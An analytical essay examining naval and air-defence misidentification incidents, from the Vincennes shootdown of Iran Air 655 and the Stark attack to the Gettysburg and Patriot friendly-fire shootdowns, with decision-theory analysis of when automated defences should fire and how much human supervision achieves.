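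General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that from the moment of the Mode 2 mistake, the officers responsible for air defence were convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the mistake was not critical because the crew would still have treated the track as "unidentified assumed hostile" without it. He may be right about the label, but his argument understates how the mistake affected the crew's thinking.

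The ship's warnings gave the airliner's pilots little help. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* reports that the UN's civil aviation body found the warnings went out on the wrong frequency and addressed a non-existent "Iranian F-14". The Navy's timeline supports only part of this. Five warnings went out on a military distress frequency, some of them addressed to an Iranian fighter, but four went out on the civil distress frequency. The pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the civil frequency.

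Even if the airliner's pilot heard the first civil warnings, he might not have known they were for him, because they described an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course and speed. The last one, from *Sides*, appears to have included the airliner's transponder code, 6760, but it came less than a minute before the missiles were launched.

### Climbing on the tapes, diving on the headsets

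In the last half-minute before the order to fire, the tactical information coordinator was shouting over the ship's voice circuit that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The airliner never descended before the missile hit. The Aegis radar and the airliner's own transponder both showed a steady climb, and the crew of *Sides* also saw it climbing.

General Crist put the reported descent at 1,000 feet per mile. At the airliner's speed of about 380 knots, it would have been losing roughly 1,050 feet every ten seconds, but it was actually gaining about 300. Checking its altitude on a console twice, ten seconds apart, would have been enough to show that it was climbing.

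The four large screens on *Vincennes* showed each track's position, course and label but could not show its altitude, so looking at them would not have helped. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an officer had to read its altitude on a small console display and remember the previous reading. The captain's air-defence adviser sat directly in front of such a display but did not check it, and told investigators that there had been no reason to doubt the people reporting the descent.

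One explanation from Fogarty's team is that the coordinator confused distance with altitude. If the coordinator called out "eleven, ten, nine" as the airliner passed those distances in miles, anyone who took the numbers for thousands of feet would think it was losing exactly 1,000 feet per mile, the rate that Crist gave. The match does not prove the theory, but the theory would explain why the crew reported a descent without anyone having made it up.

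A change in the airliner's track number may also have caused confusion. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but the airliner's number then changed to 4131. By 06:52 the number 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. An operator on *Vincennes* called up that track for five seconds. Anyone who asked about 4474 thinking it was still the airliner would have received accurate data about a different aircraft.

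The speeds the crew remembered give this theory some support. Some recalled the approaching aircraft flying at 445 or 450 knots, which is close to the distant aircraft's speed and well above the airliner's. But track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, apparently before the coordinator began reporting a descent. One operator remembered noticing a descent earlier, when the airliner was between 25 and 20 miles away, so the idea of a descent might still have come from a mix-up. Fogarty's team ruled out a different fault, in which two aircraft share one track number at the same time.

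The crew also confused later events with earlier ones. Several people recalled the airliner being at about 7,800 feet at or before launch, but it passed that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell.

A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an event unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. Their explanation may be correct, but it is hard to test because nearly any mistake that matches what someone expected could count as an example.

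A 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* focuses instead on how the crew was organised. The official investigation contains good evidence for this approach. Rogers had moved the ship's most trusted air-defence officer to the seat beside the captain's, leaving a much less experienced officer in the usual post. Besides advising the captain, the trusted officer had to report both the surface and air battles to headquarters by radio. The main voice circuit had so many users that messages were hard to get across. All this made it less likely that someone would catch a false report.

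### What Aegis recorded and who fired

Aegis correctly measured the airliner's position, course, speed and climb, and matched the right IFF code to the track. Fogarty concluded that the ship might not have fired if the captain had relied only on the combat system's data. Crowe added that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

The system was much worse at getting those measurements to the people who needed them. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF panel follow a selected aircraft. Both changes are to the equipment, so "human error" doesn't fully describe the cause.

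The crew of *Vincennes* made the decisions to target Flight 655 and fire. One operator labelled the track an F-14, another pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned the key. People sometimes wrongly cite the shootdown as a case of an autonomous weapon killing civilians. The ship did have a working Phalanx gun in automatic mode, but the crew had set it to hold fire, and the airliner was never within its range.

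*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues more carefully that human control can become meaningless when machines are so fast and complex that operators cannot properly deliberate. It includes Flight 655 among four sets of air-defence failures. The shortage of time and the crowded voice circuits on *Vincennes* fit that description. The paper's warning about trusting machines too much fits less well, because no computer recommended the shot and the officers trusted one another's spoken reports over the computer's correct information.

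The errors persisted after the engagement. At 07:19 *Vincennes* reported shooting down an F-14, and more than nine hours later its written report still gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. Crowe repeated similar errors in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, saying that the airliner had been diving and was outside its air corridor. It was inside the corridor, which was 20 nautical miles wide, and about 3.4 nautical miles from the centre.

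### *Gettysburg* fires at two returning fighters

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier group. On the night of December 21, 2024, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis retaliated sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The Americans shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

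In the early hours of December 22, local time, an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft was coming in to land on the carrier. Its crew saw *Gettysburg* launch a missile and at first assumed it was aimed at a Houthi weapon. Then the missile turned towards them. Both airmen ejected before it struck, and rescuers picked them up.

About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18. Its pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, which agrees with the 100 feet given in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

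The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. The crew had mistaken the fighters for anti-ship cruise missiles, and several things had gone wrong at nearly the same time:

- **IFF:** the ship's equipment had been failing on and off, sometimes showing old replies or none from Mode 5, the encrypted military mode.
- **Data link:** Link 16, the network through which American ships and aircraft share tracks, had also been unreliable. Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours that evening.
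- **Radar:** the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.
- **People:** the watch in the combat information centre was changing. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the watchstanders did not know that the IFF equipment was faulty.

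The cruiser had also practised little with the carrier group. *Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the strike and did not properly understand how the aircraft would return.

After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer running the group's watch took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire. That is far too slow for the kind of attack the crew thought it was facing, in which a missile can arrive within 90 seconds of crossing the horizon.

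### Why silence misled the crew

The missing identity signals did more harm because the watchstanders didn't know that the equipment was faulty. An aircraft that shows up on neither IFF nor Link 16 is unlikely to be friendly if both systems work well, but the missing signals are much weaker evidence if both are failing.

Suppose each system identifies a friendly aircraft as friendly with probability r, the two fail independently, and neither ever identifies an enemy missile as friendly. If neither system identifies an object as friendly, the odds that it is an enemy rise by a factor of 1/(1 − r)². That factor is 400 if r is 95 per cent, but only 4 if r is 50 per cent.

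Suppose nine friendly aircraft are in the air for every enemy missile. A watchstander who believes both systems work would put the chance of an enemy at about 98 per cent. One who knows that each is missing half of the friendly aircraft would put it at about 31 per cent. A captain using the 50 per cent threshold from the earlier airliner example would shoot in the first case and wait in the second, even though the screen looked the same.

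The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed made matters worse, because a crew that believes this has little reason to ask why it can't see their signals.

Reports differ on how much the equipment was to blame. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, mentions poor training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but no equipment faults. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, though the same article lists the IFF malfunction. It may not have counted software faults as mechanical.

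The War Zone's account of the full investigation is more convincing because it quotes detailed findings about both systems. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis, which it probably would not have done if one crew's training had been the only problem.

Even so, the investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. Such reliance is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Washington Times (2025)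 reports that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly, but the public version of the investigation leaves out too much for outsiders to judge how clear those data points were.

### *Hessen* and the American drone

In late February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea. Both missed, and the drone continued its mission. A German navy spokesperson told Task & Purpose that the crew had detected the drone on radar but could not identify it (*German warship accidentally fires at U.S. drone over Red Sea*).

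The drone was flying with its transponder off, according to Navy Times' *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024). Before firing, the frigate's crew tried to ask nearby allies about it, but this "didn't work", according to a German defence ministry spokesman quoted in The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*. *Hessen* belonged to a European Union mission with its own chain of command, while the drone was flying for a separate American-led operation, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

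The crew was right that hostile drones were a danger in the area. Soon afterwards, *Hessen* shot down two Houthi drones about 15 minutes apart, according to Overt Defense's *German Frigate Hessen Shoots Down Two Houthi Drones In Red Sea* (2024). Der Spiegel attributed the two misses to technical problems, so equipment failure may have saved the American drone.

### The same chain, broken in different places

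All three crews classified a harmless aircraft as a threat, but the errors began at different points in the engagement chain.

| Step | *Vincennes*, 1988 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 | *Hessen*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar found the airliner at take-off | Reduced radar coverage until shortly before the shots | Radar found the drone |
| Track | Accurate measurements, but the track number changed | Missing or unreliable identity data from IFF and Link 16 | No fault reported |
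| Classify | Crew accepted a false IFF match and a false descent | Crew took "unknown" fighters for cruise missiles | Crew could not identify the drone, and its query to allies failed |
| Decide | Captain waited at 20 miles, then ordered fire | Captain ordered fire | Crew decided to fire |
| Fire | Two missiles launched; the airliner was destroyed | One fighter lost, one narrowly missed | Both missiles missed |
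| Assess | Ship reported shooting down an F-14 | Almost five minutes without an order to hold fire | Drone flew on undamaged |

Better sensors would have done little to protect Flight 655, because the ship already had the right measurements. They would have been more useful on *Gettysburg*, where the crew lacked dependable identity data. The obvious remedy for *Hessen* was a reliable way to ask the Americans whose drone it was.

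Automatic firing wouldn't have had the same effect in each case either. Under the invented doctrine statement used earlier, the computer would not have fired at Flight 655, which was nearly 4,000 m up when the ship fired, far above the rule's limit of 150 m. But it would have fired at one of the *Gettysburg* fighters if that fighter was flying low and fast enough, as it did at the fighter with the broken transponder in that example.

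### Did the crews act reasonably?

Crowe defended Captain Rogers by arguing that a commander in combat must act on the weight of the evidence and can't clear up every doubt. The aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship during a gunfight and didn't answer warnings. Rogers had also shown restraint by holding fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it to support the report that it was an F-14.

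That defence is fairly strong for Rogers personally, because four crew members thought the aircraft was descending and a captain fighting gunboats can't check every number. It is weaker for the ship as a whole, because its own crew made the false reports without being deceived by an attacker, and the correct altitude was on a console a few feet from the captain.

Time pressure explains less than Crowe suggested. At about 380 knots, the airliner needed roughly a minute and a half to fly from 20 miles to 10. During a ten-second check of its altitude, it would have come about one mile closer. Crowe wanted Captain Rogers to fire before the aircraft got much closer than 10 miles, partly to stay outside the range of its possible Maverick missiles. But according to the investigation, that missile had a range of up to 13 nautical miles, so Rogers had already accepted some of this risk by letting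 the aircraft come within that distance.

The crew of *Sides*, about 18 miles from *Vincennes*, had much of the same information. The captain judged the aircraft harmless because of its course, its lack of radar signals, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Some of the crew thought it was an airliner. This is good evidence that a trained crew could have read the situation correctly, though the judgement was easier on a ship that the aircraft was not flying towards.

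The central disagreement is over whether a crew needs evidence that an aircraft is hostile or may assume it is until shown otherwise. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". By that standard, an airliner that doesn't hear a warning can be treated as hostile because it doesn't answer. The fighter pilots' rule described earlier is stricter because it requires more evidence than silence. A ship can't always wait for that much evidence, but silence was weak evidence of an attack near a civil airport, in a region with well over 1,000 commercial flights a week.

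doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, an encyclopaedia article, reports that Iran's government maintains the United States acted recklessly after provoking Iranian forces, and that some analysts blame Rogers's aggressiveness. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that *Vincennes* had been in Iranian territorial waters when it fired. If Rogers chose to pursue the boats unnecessarily, the gunfight is a poor excuse for having so little time to examine the airliner.

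Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no punishment. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to check the reports, but Crowe opposed it and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. In a statement, the White House called the accident "ultimately the result" of the war between Iran and Iraq (Reagan Library, 1988).

The crew of *Gettysburg* could make a similar case. It was new to the area, had just faced a real attack and had equipment with faults that no captain could repair at sea. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the risk building up in the carrier group. But the crew knew that American aircraft were flying from a nearby carrier, and aircraft returning to land were the most predictable traffic of the night. The second shot is particularly hard to defend because the loss of the first aircraft should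 have led someone to stop and check.

*Hessen*'s crew has the best defence of the three. It had tried to identify the drone, the drone gave no friendly reply, and a mistake would have destroyed an uncrewed American aircraft. The crew's superiors and allies were more at fault for leaving the ship without a working way to check whose drone it was.

The Navy's two investigations seem to have used different standards. In 1988 investigators judged Rogers mainly on what his crew had told him, while in 2025 investigators judged the captain of *Gettysburg* against the "totality of information available". Under the later standard, the decision to fire on Flight 655 would be very hard to defend, because the climb, the Mode 3 code and an officer's warning about a commercial aircraft were all available on *Vincennes* before Rogers turned the key.

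## Missed missiles and the cost of holding fire

On the evening of May 17, 1987, about 13 months before the crew of *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an attacker, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at another American warship, the frigate *Stark*, in the central Persian Gulf. The *Stark*'s crew had taken the aircraft for routine traffic, and they never fired a weapon or released a decoy. Both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21, according to *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019).

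### Eleven minutes on *Stark*

The most detailed account is Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with the investigators' opinions blacked out. *Stark* had plenty of warning. An American radar aircraft was tracking the Iraqi jet, and the destroyer *Coontz* passed on the jet's position every few minutes, describing the jet's course as a "ship attack profile". At about 8:15 p.m., *Stark*'s captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer to watch the jet closely.

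*Stark*'s own radar picked up the aircraft at 8:58. At 9:03, when it was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer, who expected the aircraft to fly past, said "No, wait". At 9:05 the aircraft turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed for about two minutes.

By then the pilot had fired the first missile. The U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, puts the range at 22.5 nautical miles (42 km), or about two and a half minutes of flight for an Exocet. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon but at first thought it was a ship. The crew sent its first radio warning at 9:08, as the pilot was firing again. The first missile hit at 9:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later. The first did not explode, but it did more damage than the second because it carried burning fuel deeper into the ship.

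Most of the entries below come from Sharp's findings. The one about the alarm comes from the Naval Institute.

| Defence | State during the attack | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Standby throughout | None in the released findings |
| Separate fire-control radar | Standby | None in the released findings |
| Operator for that radar and the gun | Away from 8:50 | Went to the toilet without telling the tactical action officer |
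| Weapons control console | Nobody at work on it until about 9:07 | The officer responsible had a second job, and the ship's second-in-command was in the seat |
| Chaff launchers | Unarmed until seconds before the first hit | A sailor had to go on deck to arm them |
| Audible missile alarm | Switched off | The operator said it went off too easily and was distracting |

Accounts differ on which mode the gun was in. Brindel told reporters that the crew was switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. According to the Naval Institute, the crew put it on standby at about 9:08. Sharp's finding that it was on standby throughout deserves more weight, because his team held formal hearings and compared the testimony with recorded radio traffic.

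Automatic mode alone might not have saved *Stark*. The gun had an intermittent fault caused by a wrongly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for eight weeks. The missiles came in about 30 degrees off the bow, near the edge of the gun's arc of fire, and the ship never turned to give it a better angle. Sharp still concluded that the combat system as a whole, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship before the first hit, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

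The Iraqi pilot seems to have made the opposite mistake to the crew's. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), Iraq said he believed his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated any ship as hostile. American tracking data put *Stark* at least 10 nautical miles outside the zone.

### *Hanit* and a threat its officers had ruled out

On July 14, 2006, a C-802 missile fired by Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four sailors. The ship's Barak short-range missile system, which could intercept incoming missiles automatically, was off.

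The first explanation was the risk to friendly aircraft. According to Greenberg, in *Inquiry*, the navy had not activated the system because many Israeli planes were flying nearby and the navy knew of no missile threat. That September the U.S. Naval Institute (2006) reported that the captain had apparently turned off some of the automatic defences for the same reason.

A navy panel later found that another officer had switched Barak off an hour before the attack without telling the captain. The captain therefore thought his ship was better protected than it was. The Jerusalem Post called this person a senior naval officer. A later report in the same newspaper, Katz's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*, described a low-ranking electronics officer who had acted because nobody expected such a missile. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t Blame the Ship*, citing Defense News, also blamed an electronic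 warfare officer, so it was more likely the junior officer.

The navy had more warning than its first statement suggested. Military intelligence said it had told the navy about the missiles in 2003. On the morning of the attack, one navy official raised the possibility on a "gut feeling", but senior officers on the ship dismissed it as "imaginary and groundless".

The panel concluded that the crew should have stopped the missile, but the navy's commander, David Ben Bashat, disagreed. He argued that the hit was unavoidable even with all of *Hanit*'s equipment working, because two other ships had detected the missile and their crews took it for Israeli jets coming home. That follows only if a person had to recognise the missile before Barak could fire. In automatic mode, Barak could have fired without a person recognising the missile, but it would also have had to avoid firing at real jets,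 which evidently looked similar enough to confuse two crews.

### *Moskva*: defences that apparently did nothing

What happened to the Russian cruiser *Moskva* is much less clear. Two Ukrainian Neptune missiles hit it on April 13, 2022, and it sank the next day. Russia at first blamed a fire and a storm. In January 2026 a Moscow military court acknowledged the missile strike and said 20 people had died and eight were missing, according to The Moscow Times' *Military Court Admits Ukrainian Missile Strike Sank Moskva Cruiser* (2026). The court later deleted its statement, which Mediazona's *Battleship in court* (2026) had reported.

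In theory, the Moskva could have defended itself. Naval News' *Chain of Negligence caused the loss of the Moskva cruiser* estimates that the crew would have had about two minutes after detecting the missiles' radar seekers, but cautions that this figure reveals little about the ship's real readiness. *The Sinking of Moskva* (Carlson, 2022) notes that the ship's anti-aircraft missiles could not engage anything below 25 m. A Neptune flies at 3 to 4 m in the last part of its flight, so the ship would have had to rely mainly on its AK-630 guns.

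A readiness report from that February, briefly posted online, listed faults in all three radars that aimed those guns and a breakdown in one of the guns. Photographs show the radars that guide the anti-aircraft missiles turned aft, in their usual stowed position. Carlson found no sign that the crew had used any of the ship's defences.

Given that evidence, the crew may have failed to detect the missiles, noticed them too late, or had no working weapon to fire. There is no public evidence that anyone on *Moskva* chose to keep a usable weapon off, as someone did on *Hanit*.

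### Why crews leave automatic mode off

Three days after the attack, Brindel said *Stark*'s crew normally kept Phalanx out of automatic because it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. This common concern was reasonable, since the gun evaluates objects by course and speed and does not use IFF replies. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reported that Pentagon officials would not discuss whether the gun was in manual because the crew couldn't program it to tell targets apart.

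Civilian traffic adds to the problem near a coast. An airliner at cruising height looks nothing like a sea-skimming missile, but one that has just taken off is low and may be heading for the ship at a speed plausible for a missile. A helicopter serving an oil platform stays low for its whole flight.

Captains also know about the accidents. Phalanx guns killed two people and destroyed an aircraft between 1983 and 1996. The clearest public case of one saving a ship in combat, that of *Gravely*, came only in 2024. A captain who leaves automatic mode off usually sees no harm, because missile attacks on the ship are rare.

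The crew of *Stark* also had a political reason for restraint. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and Brindel said the rules in force treated them as friendly. The Naval Institute suggests that briefings may have made the crew more worried about shooting down an Iraqi aircraft than about being attacked. But under the same rules, the captain was responsible for defending the ship, and the Navy did not intend to "absorb a first attack".

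These are good reasons to require a person's approval before the computer fires the gun, but they don't justify leaving it in standby. A crew worried about friendly aircraft can keep the gun ready to fire in manual or semi-automatic mode.

### When firing is the better choice

The rule used earlier to compare decoys with missiles also applies to a crew that must either fire at a track or hold fire. If p is the probability that the track is a threat, C_f the cost of a false alarm and C_m the cost of a missed threat, firing is better when

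p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a missed missile and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should fire when the chance that a contact is a missile exceeds 50 per cent. If a missed missile is nine times as bad, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

The harder part is estimating p. It depends on how good the classifier is, but also on the base rate b, the share of all tracks that are hostile. If the classifier detects a fraction d of real threats and raises a false alarm on a fraction f of harmless tracks, the probability that an alarm is right is

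p = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Take a classifier that detects 99 per cent of threats and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Here is what it does with 1,000 tracks in two settings:

| | Peacetime: 1 track in 1,000 hostile | Battle: 1 track in 10 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 1 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | About 1 | 99 |
| False alarms | About 10 | 9 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 9% | 92% |

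The number of false alarms is nearly the same in peacetime and in battle. In automatic mode, the peacetime ship would fire at about ten harmless objects for every real missile, while the ship in battle would fire at one harmless object for every 11 real missiles. If firing at a harmless object is as bad as failing to fire at a missile, the captain should let the system fire in battle but not in peacetime, even though the equipment and settings are the same. To make a peacetime alarm as trustworthy as one in battle, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000 without missing more threats.

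Rewriting the rule in terms of odds shows how much evidence a crew needs. An alarm from this classifier multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by d/f, which is 99. Firing is justified when that multiplier exceeds

(C_f / C_m) × (1 − b) / b

If missing a missile is as bad as shooting down something harmless, the required multiplier is 9 in battle and 999 in peacetime. The alarm provides 11 times the required multiplier in battle, but only about a tenth of it in peacetime. A captain could justify firing on a peacetime alarm only by judging a missed missile more than ten times as bad as shooting down something harmless, which is hard to argue if the harmless object could be an airliner with 290 people on board.

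A second check would help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, then when both raised an alarm in peacetime, they would be right about 91 per cent of the time. But the checks must fail for different reasons, and on *Gettysburg* IFF and the data link were both unreliable on the same night.

### Which base rate should *Stark*'s crew have used?

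The crew seems to have judged the risk from experience. The Naval Institute counts 330 Iraqi anti-shipping missions in the previous nine months, none of which had hit an American warship. Even if every mission had been a chance to hit one, that record would be consistent with a true risk of up to about 0.9 per cent per mission. Most missions probably went nowhere near an American ship, so the risk from one that did could have been higher.

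But those missions had also hit 40 ships, or about one for every eight missions. The Navy had warned *Stark* that the main danger was an indiscriminate attack by a pilot who didn't know what he was shooting at. That danger depended on how often such a pilot hit any ship. An alarm from the classifier in the example would be right 47 per cent of the time with a base rate of 0.9 per cent, and 93 per cent of the time with a base rate of 12 per cent. The true figure for *Stark* lay between these and rose sharply when the aircraft turned towards the ship.

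*Hanit*'s officers had a simpler problem. Calling a threat "imaginary" means setting b to zero, and the formula then gives p = 0 however strong the alarm is.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only two choices, but a real crew can also call the aircraft on the radio, summon the captain, turn the ship, arm the chaff or lock a radar on to the aircraft as a warning. Most of these steps, like releasing a decoy, have such minor drawbacks that even a small risk of attack justifies them.

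The crew of *Coontz* had done much of this three days before the attack on *Stark*. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify himself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship. The strongest criticism of *Stark*'s crew is that they left these steps so late, since none of them required a decision to shoot.

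The formula also leaves out the value of waiting. Watching an aircraft 40 miles away for another half-minute may settle the question at little risk, but waiting when a missile is 6 seconds from impact amounts to deciding not to fire.

The formula also assumes that a shot always works. If a shot stops a real missile only with probability k, the threshold becomes C_f / (C_f + kC_m). With equal costs and a weapon that works half the time, the threshold rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A faulty gun gives a crew less reason to fire when the target might be harmless, though on *Stark* the better answer was to repair the gun.

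The error rates are not fixed either, because people respond to false alarms. *Stark*'s operator did so by silencing the missile warning, and aircrews may do the same with theirs. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, ten of every 11 alarms in the example are false, so the temptation to silence them is understandable. But the crew may then miss a missile that the sensor has detected, even if the sensor detects 99 per cent of them.

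Someone has to choose values for C_f and C_m, and recent events affect the choice. The Navy let Brindel and the tactical action officer resign without courts-martial, which showed other captains that holding fire could end their careers. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral Crowe listed the "STARK tragedy" among the events in the background to the *Vincennes* shootdown. A captain in the Gulf in July 1988 had more reason to fear missing a threat than a captain there in May 1987, even though the airliners overhead were just as harmless.

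## What human supervision achieves

A captain who fears both kinds of error can put a system in automatic mode and have someone watch it. But the watcher can prevent a wrong shot only if they notice the mistake in time and have a way to stop it.

### Five controls and the time they need

Crews have five main controls over an automatic defence. They choose its mode, mark out the sectors where it may fire, write its doctrine statements, hold a key that cuts power to the launchers, and can order it to stop. The table compares each control with the 6.6 seconds available for judgement in the earlier example of a 1,000 m/s missile.

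| Control | When a person uses it | Can it work in 6.6 seconds? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Minutes to days before an attack | Yes, if already set | The crew forgets which mode is on |
| Firing sector | Before an attack, with updates | Yes, if up to date | Friendly ships and aircraft move |
| Doctrine statement | Days to months before | Yes, if already active | A harmless track meets the conditions |
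| Firing key | Just before launch | Yes, if one person can turn it without asking | One turn can release fire at several tracks |
| Order to stop | After the system picks a target | Rarely, if people must relay it by voice | It comes after the weapon has fired |

The first three work at any speed because a person has already made the decision, but that decision can go out of date. Suppose a friendly ship 3 km away crosses a gun's field of view at 15 m/s. Its bearing changes by about 0.3 degrees a second, so it crosses a safety margin of 2 degrees in 7 seconds. A sailor can't reset the sector by hand fast enough to keep up.

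The key and the order to stop let a person act on information that arrives at the last moment, but they leave little time to think. Guided missiles allow a little more time than guns because a crew can destroy an interceptor in flight. In the same example, the first interceptor flies for 8 seconds before it reaches its target. The extra time helps only if someone realises the mistake, and on *Gettysburg* the order to hold fire took almost five minutes.

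### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot

The best-studied failures of supervision involved a land-based weapon, the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hawley (2017) gives an insider's account of both shootdowns in *Patriot Wars*. An engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, he had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns.

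The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and killed both airmen. The aircraft's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Like the firing key on an Aegis ship, this put a human step in front of an automatic one. The F/A-18 was lost in spite of it:

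1. Electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. Near the expected meeting point, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. It found the F/A-18 and homed on it, killing the pilot.

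Nobody in this sequence decided to shoot at an aircraft. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Readying a launcher was harmless in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it was an order to fire. The extra human step therefore protected the pilot only if the director remembered which mode had been set at another site.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it believed there had been enough evidence to destroy the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He has the better argument about the launch itself. But his account doesn't include how many seconds were left or what the screens showed, and whether anyone could have stopped the interceptor afterwards depends on both.

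After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission. Hawley writes that the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

By his count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

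### Boredom, drills and misplaced trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that when something unusual happens they need time to work out what is going on before they can step in. He says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

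Training made the problem worse after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. It taught procedures as drills, which prepared operators for the drilled situations but not for a false track. Hawley argues that an automatic system needs operators with more skill than a manual one does, because they must understand how it classifies tracks to recognise when it has misclassified one.

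The crews also trusted Patriot too much. The Army had copied the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Nearly everything Safeguard was likely to engage would have been hostile, while Patriot covered lower airspace full of friendly aircraft. The base rate of hostile targets was therefore very high for Safeguard and low for Patriot, though both used the same kind of rule. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 changed attitudes, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

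Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. An investigator later said the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. This account comes from Hawley and favors him, so it deserves some caution, but others reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It faulted the system's displays and software and the way the Army operated it.

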